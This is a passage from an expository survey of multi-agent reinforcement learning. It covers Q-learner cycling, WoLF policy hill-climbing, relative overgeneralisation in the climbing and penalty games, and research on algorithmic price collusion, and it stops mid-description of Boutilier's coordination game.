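In *Correlated Q-learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) tried four learning rules on their own version of the soccer game. The rules are based on different assumptions about what the opponent will do.

| Rule | Assumption about the opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None; the opponent is part of the environment | No convergence |
| Foe-Q (another name for minimax-Q) | It will do whatever is worst for the learner | A mix of standing still and moving south |
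| Correlated-Q | Both players will follow a correlated equilibrium | The same mix |
| Friend-Q | It will do whatever is best for the learner | A deterministic policy that gives the ball away |

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions. When a joint action is drawn, each player is told only its own part, and no player expects to gain by playing a different action if the others play their parts.

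The Q-learners' values changed less as training went on, which could easily be mistaken for convergence. Greenwald and Hall attribute the smaller changes to the falling learning rate. When the rate falls from 1 to 0.01, the changes can become a hundred times smaller even if the gap between the estimates and the new evidence stays the same.

Friend-Q did converge, but to an absurd policy. Player B, who has the ball, moves into A's square, which gives A the ball. B expects A to carry it into B's goal on the next move, scoring for B. This would make sense if the players shared a payoff, but in soccer A has no reason to score for B. B's policy is stable because friend-Q never revises its wrong assumption about A.

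### Freezing the cycle

A falling learning rate can stop a cycle without solving the game. In the earlier table, after round 4, the matcher has 0.70 for tails and −0.25 for heads, and the mismatcher is about to switch to heads. If the learning rate has by then fallen to 0.07 and shrinks by a tenth every round, all the remaining rates add up to only 0.7. The matcher then loses every round, but its entry for tails can never fall below about −0.17, which is still higher than its entry for heads, so it keeps playing tails and loses forever.

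The joint policy is a false equilibrium. Both players' entries stop changing, but the matcher would win every round by switching to heads.

The usual conditions for Q-learning rule this out by requiring the learning rates to add up to infinity. If the rate in round t is 1/t, the matcher does eventually switch, but a losing spell with these entries that starts at round 1,000 lasts until about round 2,270, and one that starts at round 100,000 lasts until about round 227,000. For most of such a spell, an observer would see no change in the players.

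Littman's learning rate, like the one in the frozen example, shrank by a constant factor at each step. If training had continued forever, the remaining rates would have added up to about 2,170, or less than 0.6 per entry if spread evenly over the 3,800 entries of a Q-learner's table. That would have moved a typical entry less than halfway to its target.

This suggests an explanation for Littman's remark that paired Q-learners are prone to "locking up". The learners' policies cycle as each adapts to the other, and the falling learning rate slows the cycle. The final policies are whichever ones the learners have when training ends, and they look settled until a challenger plays against them.

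That explanation is an inference from the two experiments, neither of which tested it directly. Littman's paper does not report how QQ's values changed during training, and Greenwald and Hall tracked the values of different learners. The challenger's result also fits other explanations, because any deterministic attack in this game fails against a well-trained defender, whether or not it came from a cycle. QQ's 0.0% therefore shows that the pair was not at an equilibrium, but not how training led to that outcome.

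Training challengers against several checkpoints from the same run could test this explanation by showing whether the weakness changes between checkpoints. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on the last checkpoint. In zero-sum self-play without explicit averaging, the final policy is not the algorithm's output, and reporting it confuses one moment of training with the average over the whole run. The paper says researchers routinely make this mistake.

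### Where Q-learning keeps cycling

Q-learners settle in some games rather than cycling forever, and in theory matching pennies is one of them. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) analysed an idealised Q-learner that takes infinitely small steps and usually plays its preferred action but sometimes explores. They covered all repeated games with two players and two actions each, except those with tied payoffs.

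In matching pennies, exploration keeps updating the entry for the action a player currently avoids. This brings the two entries slightly closer with every cycle, so the swings die out. However, the players converge only in that the share of heads over a short period settles at one half. At any moment, each player still prefers one action, so a player who stops learning is left with a deterministic policy. This fits Uther and Veloso's finding that Q-learning did well at soccer as long as it kept learning.

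The idealised learners can cycle forever if some non-equilibrium pair of actions gives both players more than the equilibrium does (or than the worst equilibrium, if there are several). Otherwise they always converge. A zero-sum game can't have such a pair, because the players' interests are opposed. Wunder and colleagues give an example of a game that does, called Spoiled Child. The parent's payoff is listed first.

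| | Child behaves | Child misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent spoils** | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Parent punishes** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the parent spoils half the time and the child behaves two thirds of the time, which gives the parent 0.67 and the child 1.5. Both do better if the parent spoils and the child behaves, so the learners move toward that pair of actions. Their estimates rise, but then the child discovers that misbehaving gives it an even higher payoff. The parent starts punishing, the estimates fall, and the cycle repeats forever, whatever the starting values. Wunder and colleagues report average payoffs of about 2 and 1.2, which can't both be right, since no cell gives the two players more than 3 in total.

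In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depends on the starting values. Low values lead to mutual defection, where each player gets 1. With other values, the learners alternated chaotically between cooperation and defection, and their payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45. The less they explored, the longer they cooperated in each cycle.

So cycling can benefit learners whose interests partly agree. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) reports a similar result for populations that share a resource, such as internet routers choosing paths for their traffic. Each Q-learner learned at one rate from its own results and at another from other learners' results. When they learned quickly from their own results and slowly from others', they cycled and their average payoffs were above the equilibrium payoff. The opposite rates led to the equilibrium, where payoffs were lower.

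Wunder and colleagues' theorem for matching pennies covers a single-state game, and adding a second state can change how the players behave. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a matching-pennies game in which the environment switches state whenever the first player chooses heads. When the players cared only about immediate rewards, their learning in one state was independent of their learning in the other. When they also valued future rewards and did not explore, learning could become chaotic, with tiny differences in the starting policies growing exponentially. Exploration suppressed the chaos and moved the players towards the mixed equilibrium.

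Exploration did not rescue Littman's Q-learners, because the policies he froze and tested were still deterministic.

### Rationality and convergence

Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two properties that a multi-agent learning rule should have. A rule is *rational* if the learner's policy converges to a best response whenever the other players' policies settle. A rule is *convergent* if the learner's policy always settles. Convergence depends on the other players, and Bowling mainly considers self-play.

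If all players use rational rules and their policies settle, each player is best-responding to the others, so the result must be a Nash equilibrium. A rule that is both rational and convergent in self-play therefore always reaches an equilibrium there. The frozen pennies players don't contradict this, because their learning rates had a finite sum, so they had lost the guarantee that makes Q-learning rational.

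| Rule | Rational? | Convergent in self-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Joint-action learning | Yes | No |
| Minimax-Q | No | Yes, in zero-sum games |
| Policy hill-climbing (PHC) | Yes | No |
| WoLF-PHC | Yes | In most of Bowling's experiments, without a proof |

Minimax-Q is not rational because it keeps playing its equilibrium strategy even against an opponent with an obvious weakness. Q-learning and joint-action learning would exploit the weakness, but they cannot converge in games whose only equilibrium is mixed.

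PHC and WoLF-PHC are independent learners that can randomise.

### Policy hill-climbing and WoLF

PHC adds a table of action probabilities π(s, a) to ordinary Q-learning. Every action starts with the same probability, and the step size δ sets how quickly the probabilities change.

1. The agent draws an action from π(s, ·), with some exploration.
2. It updates Q(s, a) by the ordinary Q-learning rule.
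3. It takes up to δ/(|A| − 1) of probability from every action except the one with the highest Q-value, where |A| is the number of actions, and gives the total to that action. No probability may fall below 0.

A soccer player starts with probability 0.2 on each of its five actions. If δ is 0.04, one update raises the best action's probability to 0.24 and lowers the other four to 0.19 each. If δ is very large, the best action gets all the probability at once, and PHC becomes ordinary Q-learning.

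PHC can play a mixture, but it does not stay at one. In rock-paper-scissors, two PHC players circled the equilibrium for a million rounds without getting any closer. Bowling's remedy, WoLF ("win or learn fast"), has a player take small steps when it is winning and large ones when it is losing. WoLF-PHC uses two step sizes, δ_w for winning and a larger δ_l for losing, and replaces step 3 of PHC with the following.

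1. The agent updates π̄(s, ·), the average of all the policies it has used in state s so far.
2. It compares the value of its current policy, Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a), with the value of its average policy, Σ_a π̄(s, a) Q(s, a).
3. If the current policy has the higher value, the agent is winning, and it moves π as in PHC with δ = δ_w. Otherwise it is losing, and it uses δ = δ_l.

The agent doesn't know the equilibrium policy, so it uses its average policy as a substitute. A player whose current policy does better than its average is probably exploiting a weakness in the opponent's current policy. The opponent is likely to change soon, so it would be unwise to commit to exploiting that weakness.

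Matching pennies shows why this removes the cycle. Let x be the matcher's probability of heads minus one half, and y the same quantity for the mismatcher. The matcher's expected payoff is 4xy. Suppose both players continuously adjust their probabilities in the direction that raises their own payoff. Then x changes at rate 4y and y at rate −4x, and the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at rate

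2x(4y) + 2y(−4x) = 0.

The players therefore circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If the matcher learns at speed ℓ₁ and the mismatcher at speed ℓ₂, the rate becomes 8xy(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). When xy is positive, the matcher is winning, so WoLF makes ℓ₁ smaller than ℓ₂. When xy is negative, the matcher is losing, so WoLF makes ℓ₁ larger. The rate is negative in both cases, so the players spiral into the equilibrium.

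Bowling proves that WoLF converges in all games with two players and two actions each, assuming infinitely small steps and players who know their own payoffs and each other's probabilities. In matching pennies, once the spiral no longer touches the limits at probabilities 0 and 1, each lap multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the square of the ratio of the winning speed to the losing speed. If players learn twice as fast when losing, each lap leaves them at a quarter of their previous distance. Play still spirals in, but more slowly, if only one player uses WoLF and the other learns at constant speed.

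The proof does not extend to larger games, and with three players the ratio of the step sizes matters. Bowling tested a version of matching pennies in which player 1 tries to match player 2, player 2 tries to match player 3, and player 3 tries to differ from player 1. WoLF-PHC failed to converge when δ_l was twice δ_w but converged when it was three times δ_w. Bowling attributes this to the extra player, which delays the feedback each player gets from changing its own policy.

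*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes this kind of loop in a three-player game due to Jordan. If all three players show heads, only player 3 wants to switch. Once player 3 switches, only player 2 wants to, then only player 1, and so on through six of the eight combinations of choices. Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the others' average past behaviour, converges to this loop instead of the equilibrium.

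### WoLF-PHC in the soccer game

Bowling repeated Littman's challenger test on WoLF-PHC players that had trained against each other for a million steps. An equilibrium policy should win half its games in this test.

A cycling learner might be near the equilibrium at one checkpoint and far from it at the next, so Bowling continued training for another 250,000 steps, tested the policy every 50,000 steps, and counted only the worst result. He repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

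Littman's learning rate falls too quickly for WoLF-PHC, so Bowling used rates that fall more slowly. After 263 updates, the average number per entry in a million steps, the Q-learning rate was still about 0.66, compared with 0.01 at the end of Littman's runs. A losing player could still shift about 15 percentage points of probability in a single update, so the players' policies could still change substantially when Bowling tested them.

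WoLF-PHC did better than PHC, whether PHC used the larger or the smaller step size throughout, so the improvement came from switching between the two at the right times. A second million steps brought WoLF-PHC closer to winning half its games, while PHC hardly changed even after three million. Bowling takes this as a sign that PHC's policies were still swinging widely.

Bowling presents the scores only as a bar chart, and the one exact percentage he gives is the 37.5% that Littman reported for minimax-Q. He judges that WoLF-PHC approached the equilibrium about as fast as minimax-Q, even though minimax-Q computes it directly. He cautions that a firmer conclusion would require running both rules under the same conditions. Littman tested one final policy, while Bowling counted the worst of several, so Bowling's test was harder on the learner in that respect.

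WoLF-PHC also came fairly close to the equilibrium when it trained against PHC or Q-learning, and more training brought it closer. PHC's weakness seems confined to competitive games. In a grid game with two deterministic equilibria, PHC and WoLF-PHC both settled on one of them.

### Using the average policy

Another way to deal with a cycle is to let the learners' policies keep changing and use each learner's average policy over time. In matching pennies, a player that spends half its time on heads and half on tails has an average policy of playing each with probability one half, which is its equilibrium policy.

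Kash and colleagues tested averaging on their small soccer pitch. In each state, their learners choose actions by a no-regret rule, which guarantees that over time a player does almost as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. For each of six such rules, two players trained for 1,000 games and then played another 1,000 using their average policies. All six matches ended roughly level.

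An even score is weak evidence that the policies are near an equilibrium. Two rock-paper-scissors players who always choose rock also draw every game, though either could win by switching to paper. Kash and colleagues did not test the average policies by training a challenger against them. Their learners are also not independent, because each knows the other's current policy.

Averaging can also fail in games that are not zero-sum. Kash and colleagues ran the same six rules on a two-state game in which the only stationary equilibrium (one where each player's action probabilities depend only on the state) is random. In that equilibrium, player 1 chooses "send" with probability two thirds. The average policies converged under all six rules, but only two of the rules led to the right probability. The players' current policies also settled under those two rules but kept cycling under the other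 four.

The Q-values do not contain enough information to find the equilibrium in such games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that two general-sum games, each with only two players and two states, can have identical Q-values but different equilibria.

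## How independent learners settle on a poor joint action

Two learners that share a payoff can settle on a joint policy when another would be better for both, even in a game with one state and three actions each. The standard examples are the climbing game and the penalty game, both from Claus and Boutilier. This can't happen in Littman's soccer game, because its players have opposed interests.

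### The climbing game and the penalty game

In both games, two agents choose a, b or c at the same time and receive the same payoff. Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. This is the climbing game:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A joint action is an equilibrium if no other payoff in its row or column is higher. Only (a, a), with a payoff of 11, and (b, b), with a payoff of 7, are equilibria. At (c, c) both agents get 5, but agent 1 can raise that to 6 by moving to b, and agent 2 can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. The agents stop at (b, b), the inferior equilibrium, because an agent that moves to a alone lowers the payoff for both by 37 points.

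In the penalty game, k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Here (a, a) and (c, c) are equally good equilibria, and (b, b) is an inferior one.

### Relative overgeneralisation

An independent learner's entry for an action is an average over whatever its partner happened to do. Early in training the partner mostly explores, so it plays each action about a third of the time. In the climbing game agent 1's actions are then worth

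- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Agent 1's value is lowest for the action that belongs to the best equilibrium. The table is not symmetric, so agent 2's values differ (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67), but agent 2 also prefers c.

This effect is called relative overgeneralisation. A learner prefers an action that does acceptably with many partner actions over one that is best with the right partner action. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* credits the term to Wiegand, who studied evolutionary algorithms in which two populations of partial solutions evolve together. Those algorithms scored each individual by its average performance with members of the other population, so individuals that did acceptably with many partners scored higher than those that needed a particular partner.

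In the penalty game, actions a and c each average (10 + k)/3 against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, and b averages 2/3, so b has the highest average payoff whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c average −30.

Observing the partner's actions is not enough to solve the problem. A joint-action learner that weights its nine joint-action values by how often the partner has played each action arrives at the same averages as an independent learner. The learner also has to give some weight to what the partner could do.

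### Resting points under constant exploration

Random partners explain where learning starts, but where it ends depends on how much the agents keep exploring. Suppose each agent picks one of the three actions at random with probability ε and otherwise plays its preferred action. Overall, it then plays its preferred action with probability 1 − 2ε/3 and each of the others with probability ε/3. Suppose also that the learning rate is small, so that each entry settles at its long-run average. Discounting adds the same amount to every entry in a one-state game, so it can be ignored. A joint action is a resting point if, when the agents prefer their parts of it, each part has the highest average of that agent's three actions.

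Take (c, c). With agent 2 mostly playing c, agent 1's averages are

- b: −30(ε/3) + 7(ε/3) + 6(1 − 2ε/3) = 6 − 35ε/3
- c: 5(1 − 2ε/3) = 5 − 10ε/3

and a is always negative. Agent 1 prefers c when 25ε/3 is more than 1, which means ε above 3/25. Agent 2 prefers c at every ε. So (c, c) is a resting point above 3/25 although it is not an equilibrium. Moving to b would gain agent 1 a point whenever agent 2 plays c, but b costs 30 whenever agent 2 happens to explore a.

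When ε falls below 3/25, agent 1 moves to b. Agent 2's average payoffs are then 6 − 7ε/3 for c and 7 − 44ε/3 for b, so it stays with c until ε falls to 3/37. If the agents are at (a, a), agent 2 is the first to leave as ε rises. Its average payoffs are 11 − 52ε/3 for a and 11ε/3 for c, so it switches to c when ε exceeds 11/21. Agent 1 would not switch until ε exceeded 11/19.

| Joint action | Payoff | Equilibrium? | Resting point when |
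|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 11 | Yes | ε < 11/21 ≈ 0.524 |
| (b, b) | 7 | Yes | ε < 3/37 ≈ 0.081 |
| (b, c) | 6 | No | 3/37 < ε < 3/25 |
| (c, c) | 5 | No | ε > 3/25 = 0.12 |

The other five joint actions are never resting points. At almost every ε below 11/21 (about 0.524) there are two resting points, (a, a) and one of the others, so which one the learners reach depends on where they start. Agents that begin by exploring heavily start at (c, c). If exploration then fades slowly, they move to (b, c) as ε falls past 0.12 and to (b, b) as it falls past 0.081, and they stay there. They don't move to the best pair, (a, a), because neither agent gains by switching to a alone.

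Exploration also changes which joint action earns more on average. When ε is exactly 0.25, agents at (a, a) and agents at (c, c) both average 3.60, including the rewards from their exploratory moves. Above 0.25, (c, c) earns more, so the agents are right to avoid a. Between 0.12 and 0.25, they can get stuck at (c, c) even though (a, a) would earn them more on average.

With a larger learning rate, a single exploratory action can also make the other agent abandon (a, a). At (a, a), agent 1's entry for a is near 11 and its entry for c is near 0. If agent 2 explores b once, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers agent 1's entry for a from 11 to −1.3, and agent 1 switches to c. At a rate of 0.1, agent 2 would have to explore b three times in a row to cause the switch.

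### Games with two actions

In a common-payoff game with two actions per agent, a uniformly random partner cannot make both agents prefer the action from the worse equilibrium. Suppose (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, with payoffs x and y, where x > y. Let u be the payoff at (A, B) and v the payoff at (B, A), with agent 1's action listed first. Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers B only if v + y > x + u, and agent 2 prefers B only if u + y > x + v. Adding the two conditions gives 2y > 2x, which contradicts x > y, so at least one agent must prefer A. If that agent commits to A first, the other's best reply is also A.

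If the other agent commits first, the pair can still end at the inferior equilibrium. Here is an example.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −20 | 8 |

Against a random partner, agent 1 values A at 5 and B at −6, while agent 2 values A at −5 and B at 4. If agent 2 learns much faster, it settles on B while agent 1 is still exploring. Agent 1 then finds that B gives a reward of 8 and A gives 0, so it also chooses B, and the agents settle on (B, B).

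Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play A, and suppose each agent changes its probability at a speed proportional to A's advantage over the other action, which is 38q − 8 for agent 1 and 38p − 28 for agent 2. If both probabilities start at one half, p rises and q falls. The pair reaches (A, A) if p passes 0.74 before q drops below 0.21, which happens unless agent 2 learns at least about 1.5 times as fast as agent 1. When both agents learn at the same speed and start at one half, they reach the better equilibrium in every such two-action game.

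The proof depends on both players receiving the same payoff. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies Stag Hunts in which the players get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player loses between 5 and 100, depending on the game, while the other gets 3. Because the hare hunter does not share the loss, each player prefers the hare when the partner chooses at random.

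Policy gradient adjusts action probabilities in the direction that raises each player's own payoff. Tang and colleagues prove that, from a random start, it leads both players to hunt the stag with probability at most 1 − 1/(1 + r)², where r = (4 − 3)/(1 + loss). That is about 27% for a loss of 5 and 2% for a loss of 100. In their experiments, players trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used version of policy gradient, also rarely learned to hunt the stag.

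### Other obstacles to coordination

Matignon and colleagues list five causes of failure among independent learners that share a payoff. One is non-stationarity, which the Stag Hunt example in the opening section showed. The other four can occur in a matrix game.

**Shadowed equilibria.** An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint action if some lone deviation from it has a lower payoff than every lone deviation from the other. In the climbing game, the lowest payoff from a lone deviation is −30 for both (a, a) and (b, b) but 0 for (c, c), so (c, c) shadows both equilibria. Because the definition compares only worst cases, it shows a risk. Whether learners settle on the shadowing joint action depends on how often those cases occur, as the thresholds for ε show.

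In the **Pareto-selection** problem, a game has several best equilibria and the agents must pick the same one. The two agents in the opening section faced this problem when they had to match their choices of A or B. Agents in the penalty game with k = 0 also face it, because a and c each belong to a best equilibrium. The problem goes away if every combination of actions from the best equilibria is equally good, as it would be if k were 10.

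**Noisy rewards.** In one variant of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, so the thresholds above do not change. But when agent 2 plays b and receives 0, it can no longer tell whether the cause was bad luck or agent 1 playing c. Optimistic learners ignore low rewards on the assumption that their partner caused them, so they judge each action by its best result. They would wrongly choose b, since 14 is more than the 11 for (a, a).

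If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. To keep it at 10%, ten agents could each explore only about 1% of the time, but with three actions each, they have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions to search. An agent that mistakes a partner's exploration for a change of policy may also change its own policy, which gives the partner a reason to change in turn.

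### How plain Q-learning did

Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary independent Q-learning 500 times on each of these games, using the exploration schedule that worked best in their trials. After each run, they checked whether the agents' preferred actions made up the best joint action.

| Game | Runs that ended at a best joint action |
|---|---|
| Penalty game, k = 0 | 100% |
| Penalty game, k = −100 | 97% |
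| Climbing game | 16% |

Plain Q-learning fails on the climbing game even after tuning. The penalty game with k = −100 looks just as hard, since b is the best reply to a random partner, yet the learners nearly always solved it, probably because of how they explored.

Matignon and colleagues used softmax exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/τ). At a high temperature τ the choices are nearly random, and at a low one the learner almost always plays the action with the highest Q-value. They lowered the temperature by a constant factor every round and tried seven schedules on the penalty game with k = −100, with 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds each.

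| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Rounds between temperatures 25 and 1 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 31 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 320 | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | 642 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | 1,071 | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | 353 | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | 642 | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 642 | 84.8% |

They conclude that changing one setting can turn success into failure, and that choosing the schedule requires knowledge of the task. The third column, derived from the schedules, suggests a simpler pattern, in which success rises with the time the learners spend between temperatures of 25 and 1, whatever the starting temperature.

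Suppose both agents play a and c equally often, each with probability p, until agent 1 by chance plays a slightly more often than c, by a margin d. Agent 2's average for a then exceeds its average for c by 110d, because matching pays 10 and mismatching −100. Under softmax, agent 2 responds by playing a more often than c by about 110pd/τ. If 110p/τ is above 1, the lead grows as the agents react to each other, and they end up agreeing on a. If it is below 1, the lead dies out. Since p also depends on the temperature, the lead starts to grow once τ falls below about 25. Learners that cool too quickly freeze before the lead has had time to grow. With the factor 0.998, the run ended with the temperature still at 12, before the learners had finished.

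Agents that explore uniformly do not get this chance. When k = −100, (b, b) is a resting point for them at every ε, but (a, a) is one only when ε is below about 0.25.

Matignon and colleagues also extended the penalty game to more agents. If at least half play a and the rest play c, everyone gets 10. If at least one but fewer than half play a and the rest play c, everyone gets −100. If at least half play b and the rest play c, everyone gets 2. In the noisy version, that 2 is replaced by 12 or 6 with equal probability.

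| Agents | Success, fixed rewards | Success, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% |

The collapse at four agents does not show the effect of noise alone, because the noisy version also raises the average payoff of the inferior equilibrium from 2 to 9, leaving only one point to gain by finding the best equilibrium. When the learners missed the best joint action, they always ended at the inferior equilibrium.

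Researchers still treat relative overgeneralisation as an open problem for larger systems. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for neural-network agents designed specifically to avoid it.

### Resting on cooperation

The learners lose by settling on (c, c) in the climbing game, but in some games where players don't share a common payoff, they gain by settling on something that is not an equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyse this for independent Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Alice and Bob, each have 2 dollars to keep or put in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. For g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first.

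| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Alice defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet the simulated learners cooperated most of the time when g was high, with occasional spells of defection. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have been punishing each other. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism behind this cooperation spontaneous coupling.

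1. While both cooperate, each occasionally explores defection and gets 3.8. Its entry for defection slowly rises above its entry for cooperation.
2. One player, say Alice, starts to defect. Cooperation now pays Bob only 1.8, so he soon defects as well.
3. Both now get 2. Each player updates its entry for defection in almost every round, so that entry falls quickly. Each rarely explores cooperation, so that entry stays close to what mutual cooperation used to pay.
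4. The entry for defection drops below the entry for cooperation, and both players return to cooperating at about the same time.

Neither player cooperates against a defector long enough to learn how low the payoff is. Wunder and colleagues saw the same alternation in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random updates with their average effect and assume that both players start with the same estimates to find out when this happens. Cooperation can then last only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.10 at g = 1.1, 0.42 at g = 1.5 and 0.67 at g = 1.8. Above this threshold, both players end up defecting whatever their initial estimates. Below it, the outcome depends on those estimates, as in the climbing game. By their formula, players cooperate about 99% of the time at g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1.

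In this approximation, the estimates settle where cooperation and defection look equally good. This is a false equilibrium because each player would gain by always defecting, but it gives the players nearly twice the reward of the true one.

Independent Q-learners can settle on a poor joint action because each one updates its estimate only for the action it took. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate learns to play a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. One way to get equal rates is to work out after each round what the other actions would have earned, but a seller can do that only if it knows how customers would have reacted to a different price.

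### High prices with and without punishment

Firms that set prices with learning software face a similar game. In the textbook case, two sellers of identical products each gain by undercutting the other until the price is close to cost. Several groups have found that independent Q-learners charge more than this, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense.

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) separates two explanations for high prices. Collusion is genuine if a firm keeps its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut, and spurious if the firm has failed to discover that a cut would raise its profit. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for any price above the competitive level.

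To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners choose among 15 prices for a product that cost 1 to make and that buyers would pay up to 2 for. Learners without memory cannot retaliate, so any high price they charge is spurious. The result depended on how the learners explored.

- With random exploration that faded over time, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost.
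- With optimistic starting values, prices stayed far above cost. Here the learner begins with entries higher than any price can earn and does not explore at random. It tries another price only when the current one has disappointed it enough, so it can stop before it has learned what undercutting pays.

When the learners could remember the previous round's prices and valued future profits highly, random exploration also led to high prices, with profits above 80% of the monopoly level. With random exploration, a learner retaliated when its rival was forced to cut its price, so Calvano and colleagues consider this collusion genuine.

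Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that spurious collusion can arise without optimistic values. Their learners start with every value estimate at zero and explore by softmax for a limited time. Suppose they all happen to charge the same high price in every exploratory round. The estimate for that price rises while the others stay at zero, so once exploration ends, the learners charge that price forever. They never learn that a lower price would earn more.

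The proof covers only this one sequence, so it shows that the outcome has positive probability but gives little information about how often it happens. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price the learners settle on depends on chance during exploration.

Spontaneous coupling also depends on timing. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let each firm change its price at random moments and varied the probability that both changed at once. Learners without memory stopped colluding when they rarely updated together. Learners that could see the rival's current price kept colluding no matter how often they updated together, while those that saw only its average price since their last update colluded only when they often updated together.

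Other learners' actions can become correlated without exact synchrony. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that repeatedly estimate demand and then set the price that looks best. Their prices became correlated and rose above the competitive level even though the firms explored independently. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), by contrast, identifies learning algorithms that provably do not learn to collude.

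### Do the learners really punish?

The dispute since then has been about learners with memory. The strongest evidence for genuine collusion came from a 2020 experiment by the same four economists as the 2023 paper. They forced one trained Q-learner to cut its price for one round. The rival cut its price too, both prices then recovered, and the forced cut was unprofitable.

Theory shows that genuine collusion is possible for other learners. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) gives conditions under which learners that keep separate estimates of a policy and its value never converge to the one-round equilibrium and can converge to a collusive one. The collusive policies produce little in one state to keep prices up and produce a lot in another as punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning sometimes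 learned collusive prices that were best responses to each other, and did so much faster.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of the original Q-learners in the 2020 setting and then froze their policies. Prices averaged 1.78, between the equilibrium price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. The price cut and recovery seen in 2020 appeared again, but three further tests cast doubt on punishment as the explanation.

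They first raised one firm's price instead of cutting it, and in 960 pairs the rival responded with the same kind of price cut. Calvano and colleagues had already answered in 2023 that even grim trigger, the textbook strategy of punishing any deviation forever, responds to a price rise this way. So they still count such collusion as genuine, though they find it puzzling.

The next test concerned the return to high prices. In 914 of the pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point. Prices would therefore have recovered after any disturbance, so the recovery is not evidence that the learners recognise a deviation.

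The third test is the most direct, because it is Littman's challenger test with an exact best response. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in 2020. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the most profitable policy against each frozen partner, it earned 17.5% more on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one firm could gain by deviating. These pairs had reached a false equilibrium, which lasted because neither firm had found a profitable deviation.

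They also matched firms from different training runs, with learning switched off. The average price fell from 1.78 to about 1.53, which removed 80% of the markup over the equilibrium price. The high prices therefore depended on the partner a firm had trained with.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their learners differently from the 2020 experiment, which may have affected the results. They stopped after 2 million steps and reset play every 10,000 steps, whereas the 2020 learners trained without resets until their behaviour was stable. They repeated their audit with the 2020 training procedure, but on only five pairs. They do not dispute the 2020 study's finding that about half of its runs reached an equilibrium along the path of play.

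## Coordination failures that run through several states

In the climbing and penalty games, agents that fail to match get a low reward immediately and then face the same choice again. In a game with several states, failing to match in one state also changes the values the agents assign to the states that lead to it. They may then stop visiting the state where they failed, which leaves them few chances to learn to match there.

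### Boutilier's coordination game

The standard example comes from *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999), in which two agents play repeatedly and always receive the same rewards.

- In state 1, only agent 1's action matters. Action a leads to state 2, and b leads to state 3.
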